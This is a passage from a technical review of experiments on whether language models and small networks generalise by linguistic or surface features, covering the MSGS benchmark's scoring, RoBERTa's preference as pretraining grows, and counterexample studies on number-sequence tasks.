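The number doesn't show which kind of sentence the errors fall on. A network that labels all 50 target-only sentences correctly but only 14 of the 50 surface-only ones also scores 0.40:

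(50 × 14 − 36 × 0) / √(86 × 50 × 50 × 14) ≈ 0.40.

This network gives the answer 1 for 86 out of 100 sentences, which is different from making mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of sentence. Jha and colleagues score the two kinds separately, which would reveal the difference.

### What a score near zero can mean

Several kinds of behaviour give an average LBS of 0, and only one of them is random. Warstadt and colleagues say only that a learner with a score of 0 shows neither bias. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) interprets 0 as no clear preference, "suggesting random behavior". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a shared task that used part of MSGS, treats any score above 0 as an overall linguistic bias.

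| What the network does | LBS of single runs | Mean LBS | Score on auxiliary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on the new templates | All near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Gives every sentence the same label | All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the linguistic rule on half the test sentences of each kind and the surface rule on the rest | All near 0 | Near 0 | Near +1 |
| Follows the linguistic rule in half the runs and the surface rule in the other half | Half near +1, half near −1 | Near 0 | Near +1 |

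(When every answer is the same, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.)

The auxiliary sentences distinguish guessing from a mixture of rules, because a network that switches between the rules still gets a sentence right when both rules agree on it. The spread of scores across runs shows whether each run mixes the rules or different runs follow different rules. Chance alone can't produce much spread, since a guessing network's scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 on 100 test sentences and less on more sentences.

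In Warstadt and Bowman's task on words like "himself", some runs of BERT mixed two rules, classifying only about half of the test pairs by the structural rule and tending to follow the word-order rule on the others. No run followed the word-order rule consistently.

Averaging over tasks can also produce a score near 0. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, ran BERT 20 times on each pair of features, with five random seeds at each of four learning rates. The mean LBS was −0.10, which looks like indifference, but the mean was −0.95 for the tasks with title case and +0.66 for the tasks with length. BERT almost always used title case when it was available and usually did not use length. The overall mean therefore depends heavily on which surface features the benchmark includes. With a sixth surface feature that BERT used as consistently as title case, it would be about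 −0.24.

Scores can also vary widely between runs. Samuel reports a mean of −0.43 for one small network over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and plots the whole distribution of scores beside the averages. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) deals with a similar problem in networks that learn to add. Some runs succeed and others fail, so the mean describes neither group, and the paper reports the share of successful runs separately from their performance. For MSGS, this would mean reporting the share of runs scoring near +1 and the share near −1 along with the mean.

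Even a score of −1 doesn't establish that a network uses the surface rule. Warstadt and Bowman also trained BERT to recognise acceptable uses of "any", which usually needs a negative word like "won't" in the right place. Six of the 20 runs consistently sorted the test sentences by whether "any" came towards the end, a rule the experimenters had not planned for. Those runs got both sentences in each test pair wrong, so they would have scored −1 by the formula above, although they had not learned the word-order rule the experiment was designed to detect. Warstadt and Bowman add that the unplanned rule could be structural, since in their sentences the "any" near the end is also the one in the main clause.

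### What the design leaves out

In MSGS, the inoculating sentences include both target-only and surface-only examples. Both kinds are needed to make the linguistic rule the only rule based on these two features that fits every label. If a network trained on ambiguous sentences plus surface-only ones labelled 0, the labels would also fit the rule "answer 1 only if both features are present". If it trained on ambiguous sentences plus target-only ones labelled 1, the labels would also fit "answer 1 if either feature is present". But because both kinds are used, when a network's score rises we can't tell which kind was responsible, or whether one kind alone would have worked with half as many sentences.

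The inoculating sentences also always carry the linguistic label. This allows Warstadt and colleagues to compare networks that follow the surface rule after training on fully ambiguous data, since the one that needs fewer examples to change has the weaker preference for that rule. The benchmark doesn't measure how strongly a network prefers the linguistic rule if it already follows it, as most of their networks do without inoculation when the surface feature is length. Measuring this would require adding sentences labelled by the surface rule and counting how many it takes to lower the score.

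The three rates are also far apart. If a network follows the surface rule with 30 inoculating sentences and the linguistic rule with 100, the number needed to make it switch could be anywhere between the two.

Finally, as Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge, each feature is implemented more narrowly than its name suggests. "Lexical content" is only the presence of "the", one of the most common words in English, and a network might respond differently to a rare word. "Morphology" is the presence of an irregular past-tense verb, but the other class has only present-tense verbs, so a network could get every label right by detecting past tense, without distinguishing irregular verbs from regular ones. A high score on that task is still evidence of grammatical knowledge, but not necessarily of knowledge about irregular verbs. Warstadt and colleagues say that their set comes nowhere near covering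 the relevant features of words and syntax, so they can't draw strong conclusions about which particular linguistic features RoBERTa favours.

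## How inoculation rate and pretraining quantity change RoBERTa's preference

Warstadt and colleagues used MSGS to measure how a network's preference changes with the amount of pretraining text. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested RoBERTa-base, the public version, which its developers had pretrained on 160 gigabytes of text, or about 30 billion words by Warstadt and colleagues' estimate.

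### Thirteen networks and 3,471 runs

The text for the 12 new networks was about three-quarters Wikipedia articles and one-quarter self-published books from the website Smashwords, which approximates the text used to pretrain BERT. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 25 networks with randomly chosen settings on each of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million words, but had the resources for only 10 at 1 billion. From each group they kept three networks of the same size with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a network's word predictions are. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely words. The networks they kept have perplexities of 134 to 153 at 1 million words, 10.8 to 11.6 at 10 million, 4.6 to 5.0 at 100 million and 3.8 to 4.3 at 1 billion.

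They fine-tuned every network on the nine control tasks and on the 20 ambiguous tasks, each at four inoculation rates (0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%), which makes 9 + 20 × 4 = 89 training sets. They used three learning rates for each set, giving 267 runs per network and 3,471 in all. Each combination of pretraining amount and inoculation rate therefore has up to 180 runs on ambiguous tasks, or 60 for RoBERTa-base. A single pair of features has up to nine of these runs, or three for RoBERTa-base.

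Each training set has 10,000 sentences, and each run goes through it five times in batches of 16, which gives 625 batches per epoch and 3,125 weight updates in total. The inoculating sentences appear as follows.

| Inoculation rate | Inoculating sentences | Appearances in five epochs | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | One every 62.5 batches |
| 0.3% | 30 | 150 | One every 21 batches |
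| 1% | 100 | 500 | One every 6 batches |

At the lowest rate, the ten inoculating sentences are probably five target-only and five surface-only, since each MSGS paradigm has one of each.

Warstadt and colleagues chose the batch size and the five epochs after pilot runs in which larger batches and longer fine-tuning worked no better. They never varied the size of the training set, so the number of inoculating sentences and their share of the set always rose together. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether ten inoculating sentences would have the same effect in a training set of 100,000.

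### Where each network switches

The table shows which rule is more common on the disambiguating test sentences when the runs on all tasks are pooled.

| Pretraining | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | Not switched | Not switched | Not switched |
| 10 million | Surface | Surface | Surface | Linguistic |
| 100 million | Surface | Surface | Surface | Linguistic |
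| 1 billion | Surface | Surface | Linguistic | Linguistic |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Mixed | Linguistic | Linguistic | Linguistic |

The networks pretrained on 1 billion words switch to the linguistic rule at between 10 and 30 inoculating sentences, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switch at between 30 and 100. The networks pretrained on 1 million words never switch completely. RoBERTa-base has already partly switched without any inoculation, which Warstadt and colleagues take as a sign that even more pretraining could produce a more consistent preference for linguistic features.

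They describe RoBERTa-base at 0% inoculation as the only model with a consistent linguistic bias, but also say that it adopts the surface rule much of the time. In slides for a later talk, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt (2023) sums up the same result as "50/50", which is probably the safest reading.

Warstadt and colleagues call the switch a phase transition, which suggests an abrupt change, but the pooled results don't show how abrupt it is on any one task. The pooled scores could shift gradually because each of the 20 tasks switches suddenly at its own inoculation rate, or because all of them switch gradually around the same rate. The results for single features suggest that the tasks do switch at different rates, so RoBERTa-base may be "50/50" largely because it has switched on some tasks and not on others.

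### Why a test at 0% is not enough

If Warstadt and colleagues had run only the fully ambiguous tasks, as most later users of MSGS have done, they would have found four groups of networks with a clear preference for surface features and one network without it. The natural conclusion would have been that pretraining on up to 1 billion words has no effect on the preference, and that the preference changes suddenly beyond that amount.

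The LBS can't go below −1, so a network that barely favours the surface rule gets the same score as one that favours it overwhelmingly if both follow it on every test sentence. Adding exceptions separates them, because it takes fewer exceptions to overcome a weaker preference. An inoculation rate of 0.3% separates networks pretrained on 1 billion words from those pretrained on 100 million, while a rate of 1% separates those pretrained on 10 million from those pretrained on 1 million.

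Similarly, at the other end of the scale, at 1%, every group pretrained on 10 million words or more mostly follows the linguistic rule, so a researcher who tested only at that rate might conclude that pretraining beyond 10 million words makes no difference. Testing at a single inoculation rate is informative only about networks that switch near that rate.

### Differences between features

The preference also depends heavily on which surface feature competes with the linguistic one. Sentence length is the weakest competitor, and most of the networks in the study follow the linguistic rule over it even without inoculation. Title case is the strongest, and Warstadt and colleagues rank word order and the presence of "the" somewhat behind it. Warstadt also describes the bias towards absolute position (whether the sentence begins with "the") as very strong.

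Samuel and colleagues found a similar order for BERT on the fully ambiguous tasks, with title case and length again at the two extremes. For the features in between, BERT's average LBS was −0.55 against absolute position, +0.05 against the relative order of "the" and "a", and +0.28 against the presence of "the". They infer from these preference scores that length is the hardest surface feature to detect. But Warstadt and colleagues' networks scored at or near the maximum on the control task for length, so a network can detect length and still rarely rely on it.

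Warstadt and colleagues find the results for "the" most striking. Without inoculation, RoBERTa-base usually classifies new sentences by the linguistic feature, even though the word predicts every training label. None of the 12 networks pretrained on less data does this.

Pairing morphology with title case shows how much the number of exceptions can differ between networks. In a simplified version of the task, the ambiguous sentences are "The Cats Slept" (label 1), which has an irregular past-tense verb and title case, and "The cats meow" (label 0), which has neither. The inoculating sentences are "The cats slept" (label 1) and "The Cats Meow" (label 0).

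RoBERTa-base needs only 10 inoculating sentences to adopt the rule about verbs. The networks pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words adopt it reliably with 100 but not with 30. In the pooled results, the networks pretrained on 1 billion words had switched by 30 sentences, but that figure summarizes many tasks and doesn't predict how many inoculating sentences a particular task will take.

By contrast, the networks pretrained on 1 million words stop following title case with enough inoculation but don't adopt the rule about verbs either, which implies scores around 0. This may be because the test uses new irregular verbs. A network could learn from 100 exceptions that capital letters are unreliable, yet have learned too little English in pretraining to group the new verbs with those in the training data. Warstadt describes scores on the morphology control as near the maximum for networks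 with more than 1 million words, so the networks at 1 million may have been weaker on this feature to begin with.

### Learned early, preferred late

The main claim of Warstadt and colleagues is that networks learn to represent linguistic features with little pretraining but need far more before they prefer them. In the control tasks, networks pretrained on about 10 million words can already classify new sentences by morphology or syntactic position almost perfectly, and 100 million words are enough for good scores on syntactic category and syntactic construction. A preference for linguistic features without inoculation appears only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Preferring a feature therefore takes at least 100 times as much pretraining data as representing it for morphology and syntactic position, and at least 10 times as much for the other two. Warstadt and colleagues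 conclude that pretraining contributes to linguistic bias mainly by teaching networks "which features matter".

A control task doesn't quite measure what a network represents before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled sentences changes all of its weights and might teach it part of the feature. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, avoided this by freezing the same 12 networks and RoBERTa-base, and training small classifiers on their internal states. They used ten tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations. They fitted a curve to the results and estimated that pretraining on fewer than 20 million words gives 90% of the attainable improvement, or about 10 million words for the syntactic tasks alone.

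They also tested the networks without an added classifier, by checking whether each gives a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in pairs that differ by a single edit. Most of the improvement came between 1 million and 100 million words. At 100 million, accuracy was within nine percentage points of human accuracy, and training on more text added another six points. A separate study of the 12 networks, *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021), found that those with less pretraining matched or outperformed those with more on three of six sets of syntactic tests. These experiments measure different features from MSGS, but they support the claim that networks acquire much of their grammatical knowledge early.

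How much pretraining RoBERTa needs before it prefers the linguistic rule depends on the inoculation rate. With no exceptions in the training set, 30 billion words of pretraining still produce only an even mixture of the two rules. With ten exceptions, the linguistic rule becomes predominant between 1 billion and 30 billion words. With 30 exceptions, this happens between 100 million and 1 billion words, and with 100 exceptions, between 1 million and 10 million. The networks also start to do very well on the morphology and syntactic position controls at about that last range.

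RoBERTa's preference for linguistic features therefore comes late when the training data contains almost no evidence against the surface rule. If 1% of the sentences contradict that rule, the delay between learning a feature and using it nearly disappears in the pooled results. Some delay remains on difficult pairs of features. For example, when morphology is paired with title case, the networks pretrained on 1 million words don't use the linguistic feature even at 1%.

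The delay might also have a simpler cause than learning which features matter. A network may represent a feature early but in a form that fine-tuning can't easily use, so that further pretraining gradually makes the feature easier to extract. Zhang and colleagues expected to see this in a measure that accounts for how much effort a classifier needs to recover a feature. The measure improved at about the same pace as ordinary accuracy, which counts against the idea, but they warn that their method may not separate a feature's presence from its accessibility.

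### How far the comparisons support an effect of pretraining text

The 13 networks differ in more than the amount of text, and the differences aren't the same at each step up the scale.

The networks pretrained on 1 million words have 6 layers and 45 million weights, while those pretrained on 10 million or more have 12 layers and 125 million weights. Warstadt and colleagues included smaller sizes in their search because a large network can overfit a small text. Any difference between the 1-million-word networks and the others could therefore come from the network's size, the amount of text or both.

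There is little evidence on the effect of size alone. Samuel and colleagues pretrained networks in three sizes and found average scores of −0.47 for the largest, −0.52 for the middle one and −0.55 for the smallest, among networks with ordinary pretraining. The difference was larger when the competing surface feature was length, with scores of 0.68, 0.59 and 0.44. Smaller networks thus leaned slightly more towards surface features. But these scores were measured without inoculation, and several are at or close to −1, which leaves little room for differences to appear. Sagawa and colleagues' work on photographs suggests the opposite effect, since smaller networks handled exceptions better there.

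A simpler explanation may be that the networks pretrained on 1 million words know too little English to apply a grammatical rule to new sentences. Their perplexities are 134 or more, which means they predict English very badly. Although 100 exceptions were not enough for these three networks, the evidence does not establish that they strongly prefer surface features, at least on tasks where they abandon the surface rule without adopting another.

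The networks pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words have the same design, and in the pooled results they switch preference in the same interval, between 30 and 100 exceptions. The tenfold increase in text seems to have made no difference, but two features of the experiment could be hiding an effect.

One is the width of that interval, since one group could switch at 35 sentences and the other at 95.

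The control filter leaves networks pretrained on less than 100 million words mainly with results on morphology and syntactic position, which may be the easier half of the benchmark. In Samuel and colleagues' results for BERT, the two features that the filter keeps had an average LBS of +0.06 (+0.31 for morphology and −0.19 for syntactic position). The two that it removes averaged about −0.27 (−0.17 for syntactic category and −0.36 for syntactic construction). The networks that Samuel and colleagues pretrained themselves show the same pattern at lower scores.

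If RoBERTa behaves similarly, the filter makes networks with little pretraining look more inclined towards linguistic features than they would over all 20 tasks, which would tend to shrink the differences between the groups. This would support the overall conclusion, since the trend with pretraining appears despite the filter. Warstadt and colleagues also report that scores on individual tasks rise with the amount of pretraining at a given inoculation rate.

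The comparison between 100 million and 1 billion words of pretraining is the best controlled. The networks in both groups have the same design, were pretrained on text from the same sources and generally pass the controls. The length of pretraining varies, but in each group one network has a limit of 31,000 steps with batches of 1,024 and another has a limit of 100,000 steps with batches of 512. The third has batches of 4,096 in the 1-billion-word group and 512 in the other. Warstadt and colleagues stopped pretraining when a network was no longer improving, so some networks may have trained for fewer steps than their limit.

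The group with 1 billion words switches between 10 and 30 exceptions and the other group between 30 and 100. It is fairly certain that the first group needs fewer exceptions, but not how many fewer. The thresholds could be 29 and 31, or 11 and 99, so the ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to almost 10. The perplexities of the two groups are close (3.8 to 4.3 and 4.6 to 5.0), so a modest improvement in predicting words can accompany a visible change in the models' behavior after ambiguous fine-tuning.

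The largest jump in the results is between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, and the only network at the larger scale is RoBERTa-base. Other developers pretrained it, on text that includes news, web pages and stories as well as Wikipedia and books. With only one network, we can't tell how much the result would vary if someone repeated the pretraining. The three learning rates only show how much it varies with fine-tuning.

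Networks given more text usually also get more training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues discuss work by Raffel and colleagues, who pretrained a different network, T5, for the same number of steps on collections of different sizes. On tasks of general language understanding, networks pretrained on around 500 million words did about as well as those pretrained on 34 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, within limits, the number of steps may matter more than the number of different words. Nobody has shown that this holds for preferences between features, but it is a serious alternative to the claim that RoBERTa-base needed 30 billion words.

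BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion tokens, which falls between those two amounts. Its average LBS in the tests by Samuel and colleagues was −0.10, and it favoured the linguistic rule even when the competing surface feature was the presence of "the". BERT's pretraining differs from RoBERTa's in other ways, so the two can't be compared on quantity alone, but the result suggests that an even balance between the two kinds of feature doesn't require 30 billion words. On a smaller selection of MSGS tasks, Samuel reports positive average scores for some specially designed networks pretrained on 100 million or 10 million words.

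Based on the interval between 1 billion and 30 billion words, Warstadt and colleagues propose that there is a threshold below which pretraining is unlikely to help much with most applications. They note that ELMo and BERT, the first pretrained networks with major practical successes, used similar amounts of text. Consistent with a threshold, Zhang and colleagues find that the networks improve fastest on general language-understanding tasks after 1 billion words. But the results for T5 and the specially designed networks are hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold. The amount of text needed more likely depends on the network's design and how long it trains.

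### Later work on the inoculated conditions

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the inoculated MSGS conditions by October 2026, on these 13 networks or any others. Later studies, including those by Samuel and colleagues and by entrants in the BabyLM competition (described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*), report results on the control tasks or the fully ambiguous ones. These results can confirm that title case is a strong competitor and length a weak one, but not where the switch falls. For networks that clearly prefer surface features, they also have the same difficulty with scores near −1 that inoculation was meant to solve.

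The most similar recent study changes the pretraining text instead of the fine-tuning data. Yamaguchi and colleagues made two versions of Wikipedia in each of English, German, Russian and Japanese. In one version, they removed every sentence that their parser identified as evidence for the structural rule. In the other, they replaced some ambiguous sentences with sentences of that kind, keeping the total length equal. This tests whether evidence in pretraining affects the rule a network learns, but not how many exceptions a pretrained network needs later.

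Warstadt and colleagues released their 12 networks, data and code, so the gaps near the thresholds could be filled without new pretraining. Runs with 50 and 70 exceptions, limited to tasks on which all six networks pass the controls, could show whether 100 million words give no advantage over 10 million. Settling the question about RoBERTa-base would require much more computation, because several networks would have to be pretrained on the same 30 billion words and others for equally long on fewer words.

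## Counterexamples in number sequences: when a few make things worse

MSGS adds surface-only and target-only examples together, so its results can't separate their effects. An experiment on number sequences by Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) does separate them. They described a first version in April 2020 in *When does data augmentation help generalization in NLP?* In October, Jha and colleagues revised the experiment and retitled the paper *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, the title used earlier in this report. They summarize the revised results by saying that adding such examples "often hurts before it helps".

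The idea came from a 2019 experiment by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen on the word-overlap mistake. Of 300,000 sentence pairs in the training data, 1% had a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, and in 90% of those pairs the premise entailed the hypothesis. Despite the roughly 300 exceptions, the trained network answered "entailment" whenever the words overlapped. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen then added generated pairs until 10% of the data had full overlap and only half of those pairs were entailments, and the network stopped making the mistake. Jha and colleagues point out that this changed both the number of overlapping pairs and the share of exceptions among them, and that the generated pairs might have helped in some other way too. They built an artificial task in which they could change these things one at a time.

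### The number task

In the April version, each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The numbers are only symbols, and the network has no information about their size or order. The surface feature is the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The target feature, which alone determines the label, is one of five patterns:

- the sequence contains the number 1
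- it begins with the same number twice
- its first and last numbers are the same
- the same number occurs twice in a row somewhere in it
- its first number occurs again later

"Contains 1" is exactly as hard to learn as the surface feature. The last two patterns are the hardest.

The network is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a small classifier on top, and it starts from random weights. RoBERTa could already represent a verb's form before fine-tuning, but this network has to use the same labelled examples to learn both to detect the target feature and to rely on it.

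Jha and colleagues started with 200,000 ambiguous training sequences, half with both features and half with neither. They then added between 10 and 100,000 disambiguating sequences, at most a third of the training set. In October they lengthened the sequences to ten numbers and used four target features, ranging from "contains 1" to the same number twice in a row. They added as many as 100,000 sequences of each kind and trained 1,191 networks in all.

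A network could pass a test of repeated numbers by memorising which pairs it had seen in training. To prevent this, Jha and colleagues use different numbers for the pattern in the test than in training. If "3 3" occurs in a test sequence, for example, no training sequence contains it.

### One accuracy for each cell

The two features divide the test sequences into the same four cells as before. These examples use the pattern where a number appears twice in a row.

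| Cell | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 2 7 7 15 4 | 1 |
| Neither feature | 9 7 8 15 4 | 0 |
| Target-only | 9 7 7 15 4 | 1 |
| Surface-only | 2 7 8 15 4 | 0 |

Scoring each cell separately can distinguish rules that would look the same under a single score. The next table gives the accuracy each simple rule would produce.

| Rule: answer 1 if... | Both | Neither | Target-only | Surface-only |
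|---|---|---|---|---|
| the target feature is present | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 is present | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| both are present | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| either is present | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 is absent | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| (always) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| (never) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Four of the seven rules get every surface-only sequence right, and only one of those four is the target rule. The same is true of target-only sequences. The rule "answer 1 if 2 is absent" gets both disambiguating cells right, so only its errors on the ambiguous cells show that it is unrelated to the target feature.

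Four of these rules ignore the target feature, so their accuracies form two pairs that each sum to 1. Let p be the share of sequences containing 2 that a network labels 1, and q the share of sequences without 2 that it labels 1. If the network's answers depend only on whether 2 is present, p is the same with or without the target feature. Sequences with both features and surface-only sequences have opposite correct labels, so the network's accuracy is p on the former and 1 − p on the latter. Similarly, its accuracy is q on target-only sequences and 1 − q on sequences with neither feature.

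Each pair of accuracies therefore adds up to 100%. If such a network gets better on surface-only sequences, it must get worse on sequences with both features, and if it gets better on target-only sequences, it must get worse on those with neither. If either sum is clearly above 100%, the network must be responding to the target feature or to something correlated with it.

### What each kind of example teaches

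In April, Jha and colleagues added the two kinds of example separately. Surface-only examples reduced the error on surface-only tests but barely changed it on target-only tests. For "contains 1", however, a few surface-only examples brought both errors to zero. In the regressions across the October networks, surface-only examples also helped mainly on surface-only tests.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in a later version of the task. They kept the training set at 200,000 sequences and replaced between 0.1% and 50% of them with only surface-only examples. For "contains 1", replacing 0.1% was enough to remove all errors. For the other features, the networks eventually became accurate on sequences with both features but not on target-only ones.

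The four accuracies suggest that these networks did learn to detect the harder target features, at least where a network does well both on surface-only sequences and on sequences with both features. All of these sequences contain a 2, and only the target feature separates those labelled 1 from those labelled 0. A network that classifies both kinds correctly on new numbers must therefore be detecting the target feature, though it doesn't answer 1 based on that feature alone. Jha and colleagues seem to conclude instead from their results that the networks never learned to detect these features.

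That behaviour fits the rule "answer 1 if both are present", which surface-only examples can't rule out even when they make up half the training set. The network has learned that a 2 isn't enough for the label 1, but it hasn't learned that the label can be 1 without a 2.

Target-only examples have a wider effect. In the April results, networks trained with them learned to detect the target feature and associate it with the label 1. When the feature was easy enough, the networks also stopped relying on 2, and the error on surface-only tests fell too. When it was hard, they kept answering 1 to sequences that contained 2 without the pattern. Jha and colleagues find this odd, since relying on 2 can only hurt a network that can use the target feature. But the labels also fit the rule "answer 1 if either feature is present", so a network can fit them without dropping the surface feature. It is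 more surprising that networks drop it when the target feature is easy. Perhaps a one-feature rule is then easier to learn than a two-feature rule.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, study the case of surface-only examples without target-only ones. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep". Either colour or shape could explain the names. It then sees a purple diamond called a "fep", which is a surface-only example if colour is the target feature. The learner must now decide what to call a green circle.

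A learner looking for the simplest rule will say "dax", because the two diamonds have different names, so shape can't determine the name. A learner that judges by overall similarity is no better off than before, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the first fep, and has nothing in common with the purple diamond. Dasgupta and colleagues call this reliance on similarity exemplar bias. They measure it by comparing accuracy on the missing combination after this training with accuracy after training in which shape never varied. A learner that uses only colour does equally well in both cases.

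In a simple version with points on a plane, a linear classifier was unaffected by the difference, while a method based on similarity to the training points was strongly affected. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones were more affected. The two features were equivalent by design, so the networks' errors did not come from one feature being harder to detect. This makes it less likely that feature difficulty alone explains the poor target-only scores in the number task, though "contains 1" shows that difficulty matters there.

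Dasgupta and colleagues also argue that the correlation between the two features, a common measure of a training set's ambiguity, leaves out too much. In their purple-diamond condition, a quarter of the training examples are surface-only, none are target-only, and the correlation is 0.58. By their formula, a training set with about 10.6% of each kind has the same correlation. Only the second set contains examples that contradict the rule requiring both features. They find that networks trained on sets with equal correlations can behave in qualitatively different ways on new combinations.

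### Worse before better

In the October results, some of the four accuracies rise and others fall as the number of target-only examples increases to about 2,000, or 1% of the original 200,000 sequences. Beyond that, all four rise.

The trade-off in the first phase fits a switch from one rule based on the surface feature to another. Suppose a network starts with the surface rule and then begins to give the answer 1 for 30% of the sequences without a 2, regardless of the target feature. Its accuracy rises from 0% to 30% on target-only sequences and falls from 100% to 70% on sequences with neither feature. The average over the four cells stays at 50%. A researcher who tested only the target-only cell would report that the network had started to learn the target feature, when it had only started answering 1 more often. This explanation fails in the second phase, because the accuracies in each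 pair can't both rise for long without adding up to more than 100%, and a rule based only on the surface feature always gives a sum of 100%.

It isn't obvious why so few examples would cause this switch. Even with 2,000 target-only examples in the training set, about 98% of the sequences without a 2 have neither feature and are labelled 0. A network that could detect only the 2 would make the fewest training errors by continuing to answer 0 to every sequence without a 2. The networks may pick up unreliable cues from the added examples, such as particular numbers that happen to occur in them, and then respond to the same cues in sequences labelled 0. This would also produce a trade-off between cells, but the accuracies alone can't confirm this explanation.

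The harmful phase was much rarer in the first version of the paper, from April. Jha and colleagues reported there that errors on the two ambiguous cells were at or near zero in almost every experiment. The exceptions were two target features ("first and last are the same" and "first occurs again later") in the largest training set, of 10 million sequences, where errors rose and then fell as more examples were added. How often a few examples do harm seems to depend on details such as the length of the sequences and the mix of examples, and there is little reason to expect the turning point of 2,000 to hold for other networks.

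A likely example in natural language is the trade-off Min and colleagues found in BERT, whose accuracy rose on test items where word overlap gives the wrong answer and fell on those where it gives the right one. Part of the gain may have come from BERT answering "entailment" less often for any pair with overlapping words. That can't explain all of the gain, which was much larger than such a shift would produce if accuracy on the other items fell only a little.

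### The number of examples or their share

In the April experiments, the errors for most features depended on the number of disambiguating examples and hardly at all on the size of the ambiguous training set. Jha and colleagues had expected a large training set to dilute the effect of a few exceptions. They trained networks on between 100,000 and 10 million ambiguous sequences and added equal numbers of both kinds of disambiguating example. The rates varied widely, since 5,000 examples are 5% of a training set of 100,000 and 0.05% of one of 10 million.

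The ideal learner with a fixed error rate would behave this way, but there were exceptions. When fewer than 50,000 examples were added to the set of 10 million, they were less effective than the same number added to smaller sets. The two hardest features also showed more dilution than the easier ones. For this network, the number of examples is therefore a better guide than the rate over most of the range.

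The LSTM needed far more examples than the ideal learner. With an even mix of both kinds, ten examples were enough for "contains 1" but barely changed the error for the two hardest features, whose error reached zero only when disambiguating examples made up a third of the training set. Randomly reversing some of the labels raised the number needed only slightly. The ideal learner would also need more examples with noisier labels, but the calculation for it does not predict the large differences between features, since it assumes that the learner can detect both features perfectly from the start.

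The counterexamples were added to the original 200,000 sequences, so they also enlarged the training set. Jha and colleagues checked whether size alone could explain the improvement. Adding more ambiguous sequences did not help, and replacing ambiguous sequences with counterexamples gave similar results to adding counterexamples, except when almost no ambiguous sequences were left.

Adding counterexamples can also change the balance of labels, which these checks don't address. Every surface-only example is labeled 0 and every target-only example is labeled 1, so the labels stay balanced only if the two kinds are equally common. Adding 100,000 surface-only examples and nothing else reduces the share of 1s in the training set from a half to a third. A network might then answer 0 more often, which would raise its surface-only accuracy and lower its target-only accuracy without any change in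 the features it uses. This could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of example when the numbers are large, but not much of the first phase, since 2,000 target-only examples raise the share of 1s only from 50% to about 50.5%.

### When target-only examples are hard to make

Surface-only examples are easier to make than target-only ones. For the word-overlap mistake, a program can generate them by filling a template to produce pairs like "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer". A target-only example needs a hypothesis that follows from the premise but shares few words with it, and Jha and colleagues expect that people would have to write most of these.

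Such examples are also rarely pure, because a sentence written to avoid one surface feature often contains another that goes with the same label. Jha and colleagues imitated this with up to three surface features at once. Each target-only example was guaranteed to lack one of them but could contain the others. The networks still learned that no surface feature was enough for the label 1, and their error on surface-only tests fell almost to zero. But their error on target-only tests, which used sequences free of all the surface features, rose with the number of surface features. When the target-only training examples were pure, the number of surface features made no difference.

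Lovering and colleagues ran into this difficulty with English sentences and left out target-only examples. In one of their tasks, the target feature is the correct use of words like "ever", and the surface feature is the presence of "no" or "not". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is surface-only because its negation word is in the wrong place. A target-only sentence would have to use "ever" correctly without "no" or "not", and such sentences are often difficult to generate from a template. Without target-only sentences in the test, researchers can't distinguish a network that uses the target feature from one that requires both features.

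### Inoculation in MSGS, cell by cell

The number task suggests that the even mix of inoculating sentences in MSGS matters a great deal. Warstadt and colleagues' thresholds of 10, 30 or 100 sentences apply to that mix, so they can't be compared directly with counts from studies that add only one kind. For example, the 300 or so exceptions in the original word-overlap data were all surface-only.

Equal numbers in the test also prevent the worst errors in the LBS. A network that requires both features answers 0 to every disambiguating sentence, so its LBS is 0 rather than +1. But if it followed the surface rule before inoculation, its score has still risen from −1 to 0, and the score would rise by the same amount if the network answered 0 to everything. A rise that stops near 0 is therefore weak evidence that a network has started to use the linguistic feature.

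Scoring the auxiliary sentences as well would give all four accuracies and distinguish these cases. The network that requires both features would get every auxiliary sentence right, while the one that always answers 0 would get only half right.

We don't know whether a few counterexamples would also make RoBERTa worse at first. The MSGS inoculation rates, from 0.1% to 1%, lie within the range where the LSTM's accuracies moved in opposite directions, but the LSTM was learning to detect its features from scratch. RoBERTa-base adopted the irregular-verb rule over the title-case rule after ten inoculating sentences, and it could hardly have learned what an irregular verb is from so few.

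## How easily a feature is extracted, and how many counterexamples it needs

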